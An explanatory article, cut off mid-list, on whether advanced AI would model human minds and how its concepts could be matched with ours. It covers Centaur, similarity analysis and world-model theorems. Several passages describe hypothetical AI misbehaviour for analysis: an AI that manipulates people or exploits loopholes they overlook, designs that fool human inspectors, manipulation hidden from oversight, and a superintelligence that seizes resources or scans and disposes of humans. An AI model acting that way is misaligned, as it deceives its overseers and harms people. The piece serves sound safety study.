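# Whether an AI would model human minds, and how its concepts could be matched with ours

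## What it means to model a mind and to share a concept

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm. Part of the field concerns whether a capable AI would build a model of how humans think, and whether anyone can match the AI's own concepts with human ones. A human model is whatever inside an AI system represents people's beliefs, aims, traits or ways of thinking and helps to predict them. A concept is a way of grouping things that a mind or machine uses to classify, predict and act, whether or not it has a word for the grouping. An ontology is the full set of concepts and variables that a mind or machine uses to describe the world.

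The questions belong together because people act on their concepts. Someone who turns down money because the offer was unfair acts on a concept of unfairness, and a system that predicts such refusals across many situations must contain something that tracks what people find unfair. But the system need not use that concept in its own decisions, just as an anthropologist can predict which days a village will treat as unlucky without believing in luck. An AI may have a human concept as part of its model of people, yet categorize the world differently for its own purposes.

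### Four grades of modelling a person

"Modelling a mind" can mean anything from making a good guess about a person to having a complete theory of psychology. A small bargaining experiment helps distinguish these meanings. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split some money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both get their share; if not, both get nothing. *Reciprocity models revisited* (Hinz, Nicklisch and Sommer, 2024) reports a simplified version with 427 responders. In some games the proposer could choose between only two splits, one of which was always 8/2, meaning eight units for the proposer and two for the responder. When the alternative was 5/5, 57 percent of responders rejected the 8/2 offer. When it was 9/1, only 32 percent did. What would an AI need in order to predict whether a given person accepts?

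A system could simply fit the behaviour, learning from enough records of similar games that 8/2 offers do badly when 5/5 was available, without having to represent resentment. The most ambitious attempt of this kind is Centaur (Binz, Akata and colleagues 2024, *Centaur*), which is built from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a language model (a program trained to predict text). Binz and colleagues trained it further on more than ten million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, all transcribed into plain language. For participants whose choices were not in its training data, Centaur predicted better than the specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. It gave the choice people actually made a typical probability of about 64 percent, against 57 percent for the specialised models (converted from the logarithmic scores in the paper).

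In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) reply that Centaur is a model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. Their best point is that a theory rules out some patterns of behaviour, whereas Centaur's training method would fit any regularity in the data. For example, no serious theory of memory allows an event to become easier to recall as time passes, but the method would fit that pattern as readily as any other. Binz and colleagues do have evidence that the finished system is tuned to people in particular. In a set of economic games, Centaur predicted human responses with 64 percent accuracy, but those of an artificial agent with matched statistics with only 35 percent. This doesn't answer the objection, which is about what else the same method could have tuned the system to.

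A system goes further if it represents the responder's beliefs and aims. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* gives the usual formal version. In it, an agent's mental state consists of its beliefs, its goals, the rewards it attaches to those goals and the costs it sees in each action, and the agent chooses actions by their expected value.

 That 2025 paper also lets the observer leave beliefs out when the agent can see everything, since they would then simply match the facts.

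The economists Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger proposed a formula of this type for the bargaining game, and Hinz and colleagues tested it. The responder's satisfaction is the money received plus *s* × *k* × *r*, where *s* is how much the responder cares about returning kindness and unkindness, *k* is the kindness of the offer and *r* is the kindness of the reply. To calculate *k*, subtract the midpoint between the best and worst payoffs the proposer could have given from the offer. With 5/5 as the alternative, the midpoint is 3.5, so *k* = 2 − 3.5 = −1.5. Rejection costs the proposer eight units, so *r* = −8 and rejecting gives a satisfaction of 12*s*. Accepting gives 2, so anyone with *s* above one sixth should reject. With 9/1 as the alternative, the midpoint is 1.5, so the same offer counts as slightly kind, rejecting gives −4*s*, and nobody should reject. But 137 of the 427 did, which shows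 that a system can represent people's aims and get them wrong.

Beliefs matter here as well, because responders care about what the proposer meant. Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, found that 60 percent of 50 students rejected an 8/2 offer when the proposer could have chosen 5/5. In a second group of 45, where the experimenters gave the proposer no choice, 37 percent rejected it. A system that represents the responder's belief about the proposer's intentions has a basis for predicting that drop before seeing any data from the new game. A purely statistical fit can predict it only if something in its records is similar enough. Sometimes the records are similar enough, as when Centaur kept its lead after a task about spaceships was changed to one about magic carpets.

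Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and aims to others, including beliefs one knows to be false. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue that much of the disagreement over whether language models have this ability comes from confusing matching people's answers with matching the computation that produces them. They compare this to multiplication, where a lookup table can give all the right answers without computing any of them.

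Simulation is another way to make the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* describes the idea that people need no stored theory of what makes others tick: "We just do the ticking for them." To simulate the responder in detail, a system would go through the responder's thinking itself, from noticing the forgone 5/5 split to weighing the insult against two units of money, and see what decision resulted. People can do this with the mental equipment they already have, adjusting for differences such as skill. An AI that works very differently from a brain would first have to build an imitation of that equipment. A system could also simulate someone well without understanding them, just as a person can correctly sense that a friend would be hurt without being able to say why.

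Explaining how human cognition works means stating the mechanism in general terms, which even specialists find hard. Hinz and colleagues also tested a rival formula that weighs inequality by how deliberate it was. It did fairly well with two options and poorly with four. On a larger scale, *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write short programs that reproduce people's wrong answers to puzzles with coloured grids. The programs accounted for 49 percent of the 7,402 wrong attempts. On the puzzles with hand-written solutions, they were on average 19 percent shorter than those solutions. When the same procedure was used to reproduce correct answers, the programs were only 5 percent shorter. This suggests that people adopt rules that are too simple.

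That is a real but partial explanation. As LeGris and colleagues acknowledge, a program captures the rule a person applied but not how the person arrived at it. Typically, two different programs fitted the same error. In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) see this as a general obstacle, since an automated search can find different programs that no behavioural test can distinguish. They propose also requiring candidate programs to predict brain recordings.

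### What a concept is

Researchers don't agree on a definition of "concept", and the philosopher Edouard Machery has argued for dropping the term. Kaj Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015), a series of posts on the web forum LessWrong, uses two definitions. Under the first, a concept is a pattern of representation in the brain. The concept of a dog, for example, is a pattern of neural activity that links how dogs look and sound, and perhaps also the movements for throwing one a ball.

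The other definition comes from Peter Gärdenfors, who describes concepts as regions in a space of qualities, which he calls a conceptual space. In his standard example, colour, the dimensions are hue, saturation (how far a colour is from grey) and brightness, and "blue" is a region in that space. Hue runs in a circle, so violet shades back into red, although the two lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. An instrument that sorted light by wavelength alone would put them as far apart as possible, so it would group the same light in a different space from a person's.

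Conceptual spaces can also gain dimensions. Young children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass, and begin to treat the two separately at about five. Gärdenfors suspects that most of the effort in learning a concept goes into acquiring a new dimension of this sort, and that dividing it up afterwards is comparatively easy. Sotala worried about AI systems that add dimensions no human has.

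The series is an early statement of the matching question for AI. It includes the conjecture that, for a given learning task and kind of data, there may be one best way to organise the data, which any good learner will tend to find. People and machines could then end up with similar concepts even if they learned by different mechanisms. Sotala wrote a companion paper, which the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced as accepted for a 2015 workshop. The paper drew on evidence that the brain forms concepts by a fairly small set of rules, which engineers might imitate. It also listed difficulties, including the role of bodies and social life in human concepts.

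Sotala conceded to a commenter that the conjecture needs two more assumptions. The first is that the same organisation is best for both living cells and digital computers, which Sotala thought unlikely to be literally true. The second is that evolution has brought the brain close to that optimum. This is plausible for combining sight with touch but doubtful for abstract mathematics, which is too recent for the brain to have evolved much to handle it. The commenter's best evidence was from vision, where brains and artificial networks trained on natural images both develop early detectors for edges at particular angles and scales. Evidence from language is harder to interpret. Programs that learn from text arrange words in ways people recognise, but Sotala pointed out that people wrote the text, so the programs may just be recovering an arrangement already in it.

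### What goes on inside a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the network receives text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and shifts all the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers then usually train the model further on sample answers and on judgements of its own answers. Nobody enters a definition of "unfair" at any point. Centaur's extra training also worked by predicting the next token, but Binz and colleagues left Llama's own weights as they were and adjusted only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number. They also counted errors only on the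 tokens that recorded a person's response, so that the training adjusted the added weights only to predict people's responses better.

While the network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every input. A representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about something and that the network can use. Suppose a researcher can tell from one layer's activation whether a 5/5 split was available. If she alters the part of the pattern that carries this information and the model's prediction doesn't change, she has little reason to think the network was using that information.

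### Comparing two sets of concepts

If a concept is a pattern, a person's concept of a lemon is hard to match directly with a model's, because no neuron in the brain corresponds in advance to any particular number in the network. Researchers instead compare relations between items. They ask a person how alike various items are, measure how alike the same items are in the model, and check whether the results agree. A similarity matrix is a table of these numbers for every pair of items. The numbers can come from ratings for people, and for a model they often come from the angle between two activations, which are lists of numbers. For example, the lists (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 6/10, or 0.6, and two lists pointing the same way score 1.

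Take four fruits and some invented numbers.

| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| cherry, strawberry | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| cherry, lemon | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| cherry, grapefruit | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| strawberry, lemon | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| strawberry, grapefruit | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| lemon, grapefruit | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, correlates the two columns. To calculate the correlation, we subtract each column's average (0.43 and 0.50) from its entries, multiply the results row by row, and add the products to get 0.44. We then divide by 0.459, the square root of the product of the two columns' summed squared deviations. The correlation is 0.96, where 1 would mean that the columns rise and fall in exact proportion.

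That score could arise even if the person was judging taste and the model only colour. If the grapefruit is a yellow one, the two sweet fruits are red and the two sour ones are yellow, so both ways of judging produce the same groups. A banana is sweet and yellow, so adding it reveals the difference. The person rates its similarity to the cherry as 0.7, to the strawberry as 0.8, and to each of the others as 0.2. The model gives 0.3 for the cherry, 0.2 for the strawberry, 0.9 for the lemon and 0.8 for the grapefruit. Over the ten pairs, the correlation falls to 0.14. A high score shows that two systems arrange the tested items similarly, but they may be using completely different properties that coincide in those items.

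Even a perfect RSA score would not show that the underlying features match, because RSA compares only tables of relations, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes. For example, applying the same rotation to every activation in a model changes what each individual number responds to but leaves the cosine table unchanged. The paper also notes that raw similarity scores can be biased when activations have many dimensions and there are few items.

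A similarity score does not always show whether two networks do the same thing. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) showed that in simple linear networks, when the task left the internal arrangement free, RSA scores varied unpredictably even between networks that computed the same function. The scores were informative only when a further constraint forced a single arrangement. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), using a different measure, found that networks with nearly identical representations almost always performed a task equally well, but that networks with quite different representations often did too. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two systems do different things.

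Comparing a model with people calls for further care, because a closer match with brain activity may not mean that the model thinks more like a person. Centaur's activations predicted brain scans better than the original Llama's did. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito et al., 2026) argues that such a match can arise merely because the person and the model faced similar descriptions and similar demands. In the paper's tests, models without Centaur's special training also reached high levels of agreement with brain activity.

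## The arguments that a capable AI would model human minds

Centaur predicts people well because its developers trained it on records of people's choices. There are five main arguments that a capable AI would model people even if nobody built it for that purpose. They support different kinds of modelling, from fitting people's behaviour to explaining how human cognition works. Some of them might not apply to a much more powerful AI, because they assume that the AI learns from people or needs their cooperation.

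### Predicting what people write

Language models learn by predicting text, which gives the most direct argument.

1. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from.
2. What a writer puts next depends on what the writer believes and wants.
3. A system that infers those beliefs and aims therefore predicts the text better than one that doesn't.
4. Training favours whatever improves prediction.
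5. So training tends to produce systems that represent writers' beliefs and aims.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this on a toy encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article has one author, who writes only what they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small language model on them without author labels.

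Of the articles that the model produced, 31 percent fitted a type A author, 33 percent a type B author, and the rest only a type O author. Andreas then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from a network's activations. It identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the activations at the fifth token. When Andreas set the model's starting activation to the average for type A articles, the model produced type A statements 89 percent of the time. So the model had learned a distinction between authors that nobody had labelled, and its output depended on that distinction.

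This was an easy case, since the authors differed only in which list of statements they believed. Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a language model on 82 million Amazon reviews. The training data did not include the star ratings, but a single neuron in the model predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92 percent accuracy. Holding that neuron at its highest or lowest value controlled whether the model wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

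An attitude to a pair of trousers is much simpler than a set of beliefs, and Andreas claims only that language models sometimes form "approximate, partial representations" of what writers believe, want and intend. Models in 2022 often failed to do this. In one passage by GPT-3, the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, yet their mother always made it for them as a child, which no single author could believe. But when the same model continued a story about a physicist called Pat, it had Pat predict that a bowling ball and a leaf would fall at the same rate in a vacuum. When the prompt said instead that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat expect the ball to land first.

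Much text depends on things other than its writer's state of mind. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a 2023 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, gives the example of a list in which each entry is the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves. Writing such a list is easy because the author can pick the primes first, but predicting the primes requires factoring the product. Similarly, the results section of a scientific paper depends on how the experiment turned out. This doesn't defeat the argument, which requires only that a lot of text reflect what people think. But predicting text well can take knowledge and skills that the writers lacked.

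Yudkowsky also argues that predicting people doesn't require thinking like them. An actress might know you so well that she can guess which mistakes you will make and perform them on stage. She needs an accurate model of your errors, but she doesn't have to be error-prone herself. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if systems trained to predict people ended up thinking as humans do.

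A commenter on *GPTs are predictors not imitators* objected that brains also work partly by minimising error in predicting what the senses will report. In the limit, predicting the senses is as hard as predicting the internet. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the essay only to rebut the idea that an AI trained to imitate human text could never become smarter than the people who wrote it. The essay does rebut that idea, but the further inference that a different training task leads to a different way of thinking is weaker, because it depends on the details of the data and the network.

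Another comment there distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The first is about the text a language model generates. The writer janus calls language models "simulators" because they learn how text tends to unfold, much as the laws of physics determine how the world unfolds, and characters with beliefs and aims appear in the text as the model continues it. The second claim, which doesn't follow from the first, is that the network contains a detailed working copy of someone's mind.

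The claim about training has critics too. Rewarding perfect prediction doesn't guarantee that any real network will come close to it, so the argument needs evidence from trained models, of the kind Andreas collected. One review of Yudkowsky's essay adds that the question was already losing practical relevance by 2024, because developers had begun to use AI-generated data and human ratings as well as human text. But that training usually supplements text prediction, and human ratings give a system something new about people to predict.

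So the argument supports a rough representation of people's beliefs and aims, but does not settle whether an AI simulates anyone. It also depends on the training data, and applies only weakly to an AI that learned mainly from its own experiments or from the output of other AIs. Such an AI could still keep a model of humans it had acquired earlier, since later training need not remove it.

### Planning around people

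Another argument is about what an AI would need in order to act, whatever it learned from.

1. A capable AI will pursue goals that take many steps.
2. An agent that can reliably achieve a wide range of such goals must contain an accurate model of what its actions lead to.
3. What its actions lead to will often depend on how people respond.
4. So it must contain a model of how people respond.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove mathematically that such an agent must contain a model. They assume an environment with a finite set of states and at least two possible actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability *P*. The agent can see which state it is in, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. Each goal is either a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then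 another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance, so *δ* limits how far it can fall short.

Given such an agent, an observer can estimate *P* just by watching which actions it chooses for which goals. The error of the estimate is at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ].

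The bargaining experiment illustrates the method. Suppose the agent can offer an 8/2 split when 5/5 was available, and the next state is either acceptance or rejection. The observer gives it a goal that it can meet either by pressing the left button and then getting at most 40 rejections in 100 offers, or by pressing the right button and then getting more than 40. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely outcome. The observer repeats this with 50, 60 and so on, and looks for the number at which the agent switches buttons. If it switches at about 57, its choices contain the information that people reject the offer about 57 percent of the time, the rate Hinz and colleagues found.

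With *P* = 0.57 and *δ* = 0.1, an agent that can manage goals of 101 sub-goals must encode the rejection rate to within about 7 percentage points. At 1,001 sub-goals, the margin falls to about 2 points. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If one person in a thousand would respond to the offer by calling the police, the possible error at 101 sub-goals is nearly five times that probability, so the agent could encode nothing about this reaction and still count as competent.

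Richens and colleagues also prove an exception for short-sighted agents. An agent that only ever needs to reach the right state in the next step can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. In experiments, the method worked better than the proof guarantees. The researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee no longer covered them, but the recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

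This is a firmer basis than the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which people often cite for the claim that anything that controls a system must model it. Richens and colleagues point out that, under that theorem, an agent would count as a model even if it did the same thing in every state.

The proof treats people as part of the environment, but real people break its assumptions. It requires the probabilities to stay fixed, but someone who has received ten insulting offers may react differently to the eleventh. It also requires the agent to see the full state, and resentment is hidden. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part and to agents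 that choose partly at random. For randomised agents, the proof requires *δ* to be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough. The extended result still requires the probabilities to stay fixed.

Another objection is that the environment might not include people. A Go program or a system that predicts how proteins fold can do its job without modelling people. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for quite different things, and that no such model has to capture every aspect of the environment. The best reply is that the theorem is about general agents. A system that could run a company or carry out a building project would constantly deal with customers, officials and colleagues, and it could not do either job competently while ignoring these people.

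Even then, it only has to contain a set of probabilities for what people do, which is the grade of fitting behaviour. To conclude that it also represents beliefs and aims, we need a further argument: there are far too many situations to learn each reaction separately, and knowing someone's aims helps to predict what they will do in situations that have never come up, such as the version of the bargaining game in which the proposer had no choice. This makes a model of beliefs and aims likely, but the theorem doesn't require one.

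An AI has this reason to model people for as long as they can affect whether it succeeds. Even if it no longer needed their help, it would still have to predict them if they could switch it off or compete with it for resources. Once they could do neither, it would have no more reason to model them for planning than to model any other animal.

### Learning what people want

Developers may also build human models in on purpose.

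1. People want AI systems to do what they want, including in areas where nobody can write down exactly what that is.
2. The main methods for achieving this have the AI learn from people's choices, statements or approval.
3. A system that learns from these has to predict them.
4. So developers will give AI systems human models.

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, list five AI safety research programmes that usually involve modelling humans. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI infers a person's aims from what they do. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Iterated distillation and amplification trains an AI to reproduce the work of people helped by earlier AIs. The other two are recursive reward modelling and value learning. Kumar and Garrabrant add that some of the technical results might still hold if an algorithm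 replaced the human.

For some tasks, an algorithm can check success without anyone having to learn human preferences. A program can check who has won a game of Go or whether a proof is valid. But most of what people want isn't like this. A written objective for a new transport system would almost certainly leave out something its passengers care about.

Researchers also disagree about how much human modelling these methods involve. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a conversation between Scott Garrabrant of MIRI and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Shah initially argued that the amount depends mainly on the task. An AI for marketing will learn a lot about people whatever the training method, while an AI for physics need not learn much. Garrabrant replied that these methods also have people judge how the AI reaches its answers, and that these judgements carry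 a lot of information about human thinking even when the subject is physics. Shah accepted this. As a rough illustration, using numbers he admitted to making up, he suggested that feedback on the reasoning might give a physics AI ten times as much information about humans, but a marketing AI only 1 percent more.

How deeply an AI models people depends on how it learns what they want. It can predict whether people will approve of an outcome by fitting their past answers, but to infer their aims from their behaviour, it has to represent those aims. If training succeeded in making an AI aim at what people want, it would need to model them however powerful it became, because its own goal would refer to them. If training had only taught it to collect good ratings, it would no longer need to model them once it could get the ratings some other way.

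### Finding people interesting

Elon Musk gave a more hopeful version of the argument when he introduced his company xAI in July 2023.

1. Developers can build an AI that is "maximally curious" and wants above all to understand the universe.
2. Humans are among the most interesting things in the universe.
3. So the AI would want to study humans, and would keep them around.

Musk offered this as a safety plan, arguing that to such an AI "humanity is just much more interesting than not". The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on Astral Codex Ten. He objected that an AI's curiosity about humans might not protect them, since many scientists are curious about fruit flies and the flies usually fare badly.

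Alexander doubts that anyone knows how to build such an AI. Developers could reward an AI for acting curious and still end up with one that had a different goal, which happened to produce the same behaviour during training. For example, it might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easier if the solar system were empty. It might also find the wrong things interesting, such as random noise, which is more complex than a person by some mathematical definitions.

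These objections weaken the hope that the AI would keep people safe more than the claim that it would model them. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, dispose of the originals, and run many low-fidelity simulations that need little compute, to learn the general principles of intelligent life. The AI would then model humans extensively, well enough to explain how minds work, but it would eventually stop. Alexander compares it to scientists who have built colonies of contented rats, learned what happens, and moved on to other experiments.

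The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still describes "truth" and "curiosity" as xAI's plan. They make a different objection there, in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, where they argue that an AI could do everything curiosity does for people by calculating what a piece of information is worth, without having the emotion.

The bargaining game can illustrate such a calculation. Suppose an AI is the proposer, 57 percent of responders would reject 8/2, and everyone would accept 5/5. Offering 8/2 earns the AI 0.43 × 8 = 3.44 units on average, so it does better by offering 5/5 and earning 5. If it knew in advance which kind of responder it faced, it would offer 8/2 only to those who would accept, and its average would rise to 0.43 × 8 + 0.57 × 5 = 6.29. Learning about the responder is therefore worth up to 1.29 units. If the AI could take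 all ten units without the responder's agreement, the information would be worth nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could investigate odd things without being curious, even when no one could calculate the benefit in advance. Someone might, for example, dig at an odd patch of ground and find treasure. The AI could notice from past cases that checking odd things is often useful when it takes little effort, and adopt a policy of doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a language model might come to value exploration for its own sake, as humans did.

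Even then, they doubt that humans would hold its interest. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* describes an AI that loves symmetry. Humans are fairly symmetrical and make many wheels, but the same atoms could make far more symmetrical things. If the AI's taste did favour humans, it would breed more symmetrical ones and keep them using few resources, much as farmers have done with chickens. *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* similarly argues that an AI that wanted interesting minds to study could build better ones.

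If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, curiosity gives an AI few reasons to model people beyond those it already has from planning, and the planning reasons end when people can no longer affect its plans. An AI that wanted to understand things for their own sake would still have a reason to model people after that, but only until it had learned what it wanted to know.

### Studying people as a sample of evolved minds

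The remaining argument gets going only when the AI is already very powerful.

1. An AI that spreads through space might meet other civilisations, or AIs that they built.
2. Such a meeting could be dangerous, so the AI has reason to work out in advance what it might find.
3. Humans are the only known example of an evolved species with advanced technology.
4. So the AI has reason to study humans and their history, whatever its goals are.

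Supporters of this argument apply it even to an AI that only wants to make as many gold atoms as possible. Such an AI would have no interest in people for their own sake, but it would not want aliens to take its gold.

However, humans may not be very good evidence. If AIs usually replace the species that build them, an AI should expect to meet other AIs, and it could learn more by studying itself and its own history. It could also design new forms of life and run experiments on them, which would test a hypothesis better than studying the record of a single planet. With only one example, it's hard to tell which human traits evolution tends to produce and which are accidents of life on Earth. Supporters reply that having only one example also makes the record valuable, because nobody could replace it if it were lost.

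Another objection is that the AI would soon learn most of what humans could teach it about aliens, so it would devote only a tiny part of its resources to studying humans. That seems plausible, but a tiny part of an interstellar civilisation's resources could still be enough to build a very detailed model of humanity.

An AI wouldn't need living people for any of this. A record of their brains and history, or an occasional simulation, might be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar possibility in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, in which an AI sells its record of Earth to aliens, who run digital copies of people for their own purposes. They call it the most plausible story they know in which humans go on living after such an AI arrives, but they don't consider it a happy one.

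The AI would do this research to gain general knowledge of how evolution shapes minds, so the argument supports the grade of explanation, perhaps with simulations as a means to it. The AI would have this reason even if people had no power, and the reason could last as long as the AI expected to meet strangers. But it rests on a guess about how likely such a meeting is, and there is very little evidence either way.

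### The case for avoiding human models

Most of these arguments suggest that models of humans will be hard to avoid. Kumar and Garrabrant think researchers should put more effort into avoiding them anyway, alongside the existing work on systems that learn from people. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge outcomes, such as approving whatever looks good to them. In their view, models of humans capture these procedures, which may not match what people actually want.

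Their main example is an AI that designs a city's transport system. Engineers test it on invented cities, and its designs look good to them. Their approval is a more useful check if the AI had no way to aim at it. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 possible designs are good and all of those look good, but 5 percent of the 9,900 bad ones, or 495, look good too. An AI that searched only for designs people would approve of would pick from these 595, of which 17 percent are good. Now suppose that another AI knows nothing about people's judgement but enough about transport that half its designs are good. If 5 percent of its bad designs also look good, then 95 percent of the designs that pass inspection are good.

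A real system would know about both transport and people, so the difference would be smaller. Kumar and Garrabrant also admit that the problem never goes away completely, because engineers who keep rejecting designs and adjusting the AI until one passes are selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that this selection pressure is weaker, because it acts only once per round of testing, while an AI with a human model can aim at approval throughout its own search.

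A programming error could also reverse the sign of the AI's goal, in which case a goal about puzzles would be better than one about human welfare. An AI that understands human psychology can work out which loopholes people will overlook and how to manipulate them. And if it cares about human values, outsiders can threaten those values to control it.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge the difficulties of avoiding human models. Someone with an AI that could prove any theorem, or assemble materials atom by atom, would still have to work out how to use it to make the world better. Many tasks also carry information about people. A transport system is designed for passengers, and even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever wrote them. Copying parts of human thinking may also be the best way to make an AI perform well.

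By 2021, Garrabrant had come to emphasise another reason, which he explained to Shah in the conversation that Bensinger published. If researchers learn to inspect what an AI is thinking about, they might be able to tell whether it is thinking about physics or people. Garrabrant was much less hopeful that they could tell whether an AI thinking about people is trying to help or manipulate them. A rule against thinking about people at all would therefore be easier to enforce.

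Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in an AI that models people, but was more optimistic about oversight. Human feedback on an AI's reasoning teaches it about people, but also lets people correct that reasoning. Without such feedback, the AI would have to discover how to reason by something like an evolutionary process, and it might arrive at methods that no one could follow. Garrabrant accepted that this was a real risk of the approach, and claimed only that the two risks were different enough for researchers to work on both.

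Shah also doubted that such an AI would be useful enough. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, shows that an AI can do some valuable science without modelling people. But Shah thought that training such an AI to reason well about science in general probably wouldn't work, because learning to reason from humans is so much easier. Shah thought the plan that relied on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant didn't claim to have a plan that was likely to work, and so wanted to keep several options open.

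Shah's most interesting objection is that a more capable AI might learn about people on its own. An AI that knows little about people will struggle to deceive them, so a moderately superhuman physics AI may be fairly safe. But a far more capable one might want more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world and the people in it. It could learn quickly, and nobody would have taught it to care about people. This is the argument from planning again, and if it is sound, keeping people out of the training data only delays the point at which the AI models them. Garrabrant agreed that the approach could not work forever, and saw it as a way to get through an early period.

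In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. This has become harder to put into practice, because it would mean giving up the way language models are trained, which starts with human text and has produced today's most capable systems.

### Whether a model of a person could be a person

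Another reason Kumar and Garrabrant give for avoiding human models is that an AI's simulation of a person might be able to suffer if it were detailed enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime", which other writers usually spell "mindcrime".

The worry applies even if the AI isn't cruel. It might simulate someone to predict what they will do, then delete the simulation once it has the answer. It might also run many simulations of each person, to see how they would react to different offers or to allow for what it doesn't know about them. Simulated people could then far outnumber real ones. The AI might model minds even when its task isn't about psychology. For example, working out what the instructions on a toaster mean involves guessing what their author had in mind.

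The usual reply is that an efficient predictor would not simulate individuals. If an AI didn't know a responder's *s*, the weight on returning kindness and unkindness in the bargaining formula, it could assign a probability to each possible value and calculate the chance of a rejection without simulating any particular person's thoughts. Nobody would suppose that such a calculation could suffer. An AI that could build a detailed model of the human mind could probably also find shortcuts like this.

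This makes the worry less likely to come true, but doesn't remove it. A model could be conscious without being an exact copy of anyone or believing that it is the person it represents. A shortcut might leave out most of a mind and still compute the rest in enough detail to be conscious. A commenter on *GPTs are predictors not imitators* argues that one can predict things without simulating them, but that the more the prediction has to reveal, the more the predictor's workings must correspond to a simulation. So the risk is low for an AI that fits patterns in people's behaviour or represents their aims with a few numbers, and it increases as the AI comes closer to simulating their thinking.

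One proposed safeguard is a test that sorts programs into "definitely not a person" and "don't know", so that an AI could run only the programs in the first group. The test could put some harmless programs in the "don't know" group, but it must never clear a program that is a person. To be useful, it must also clear some programs complex enough to predict people well. Nobody knows how to write such a test. Asking a powerful AI to work it out could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, because the AI might simulate people thinking about what makes someone a person.

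## What present systems represent about people

Researchers have looked inside existing language models for the models of people that these arguments predict. The simplest to study is the user model, the part of a human model that covers the person the system is talking to. Harder studies test whether a language model tracks what someone else believes, and whether a system that predicts human choices has captured how people think.

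### What a model guesses about its user

A chatbot can pitch an explanation at a beginner even if the user never mentioned being one. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to extract and rewrite a model's guesses about its user. They chose 13 attributes, of which five are demographic (gender, continent, education, income and political orientation) and eight describe how the person comes across in the conversation, such as their emotional state, their trust in AI, and whether their intentions are good. The method uses several copies of the same language model and changes none of their weights.

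1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user. The researchers record the probability it gives to each answer, averaged over different wordings and orders of the options.
2. A copy called the teacher reads the conversation without the questions. A matrix *A* compresses its activation *h* at one layer, a list of 4,096 numbers, into a user vector *v* = *Ah* of only 128 numbers.
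3. Another copy, called the student, receives a question about the user but never sees the conversation. A second matrix, *B*, expands the user vector to full size, and the researchers add the result to the student's activation at the same layer.
4. A training program adjusts *A* and *B* until the student's probabilities are as close as possible to the ones the model gave after reading the conversation.

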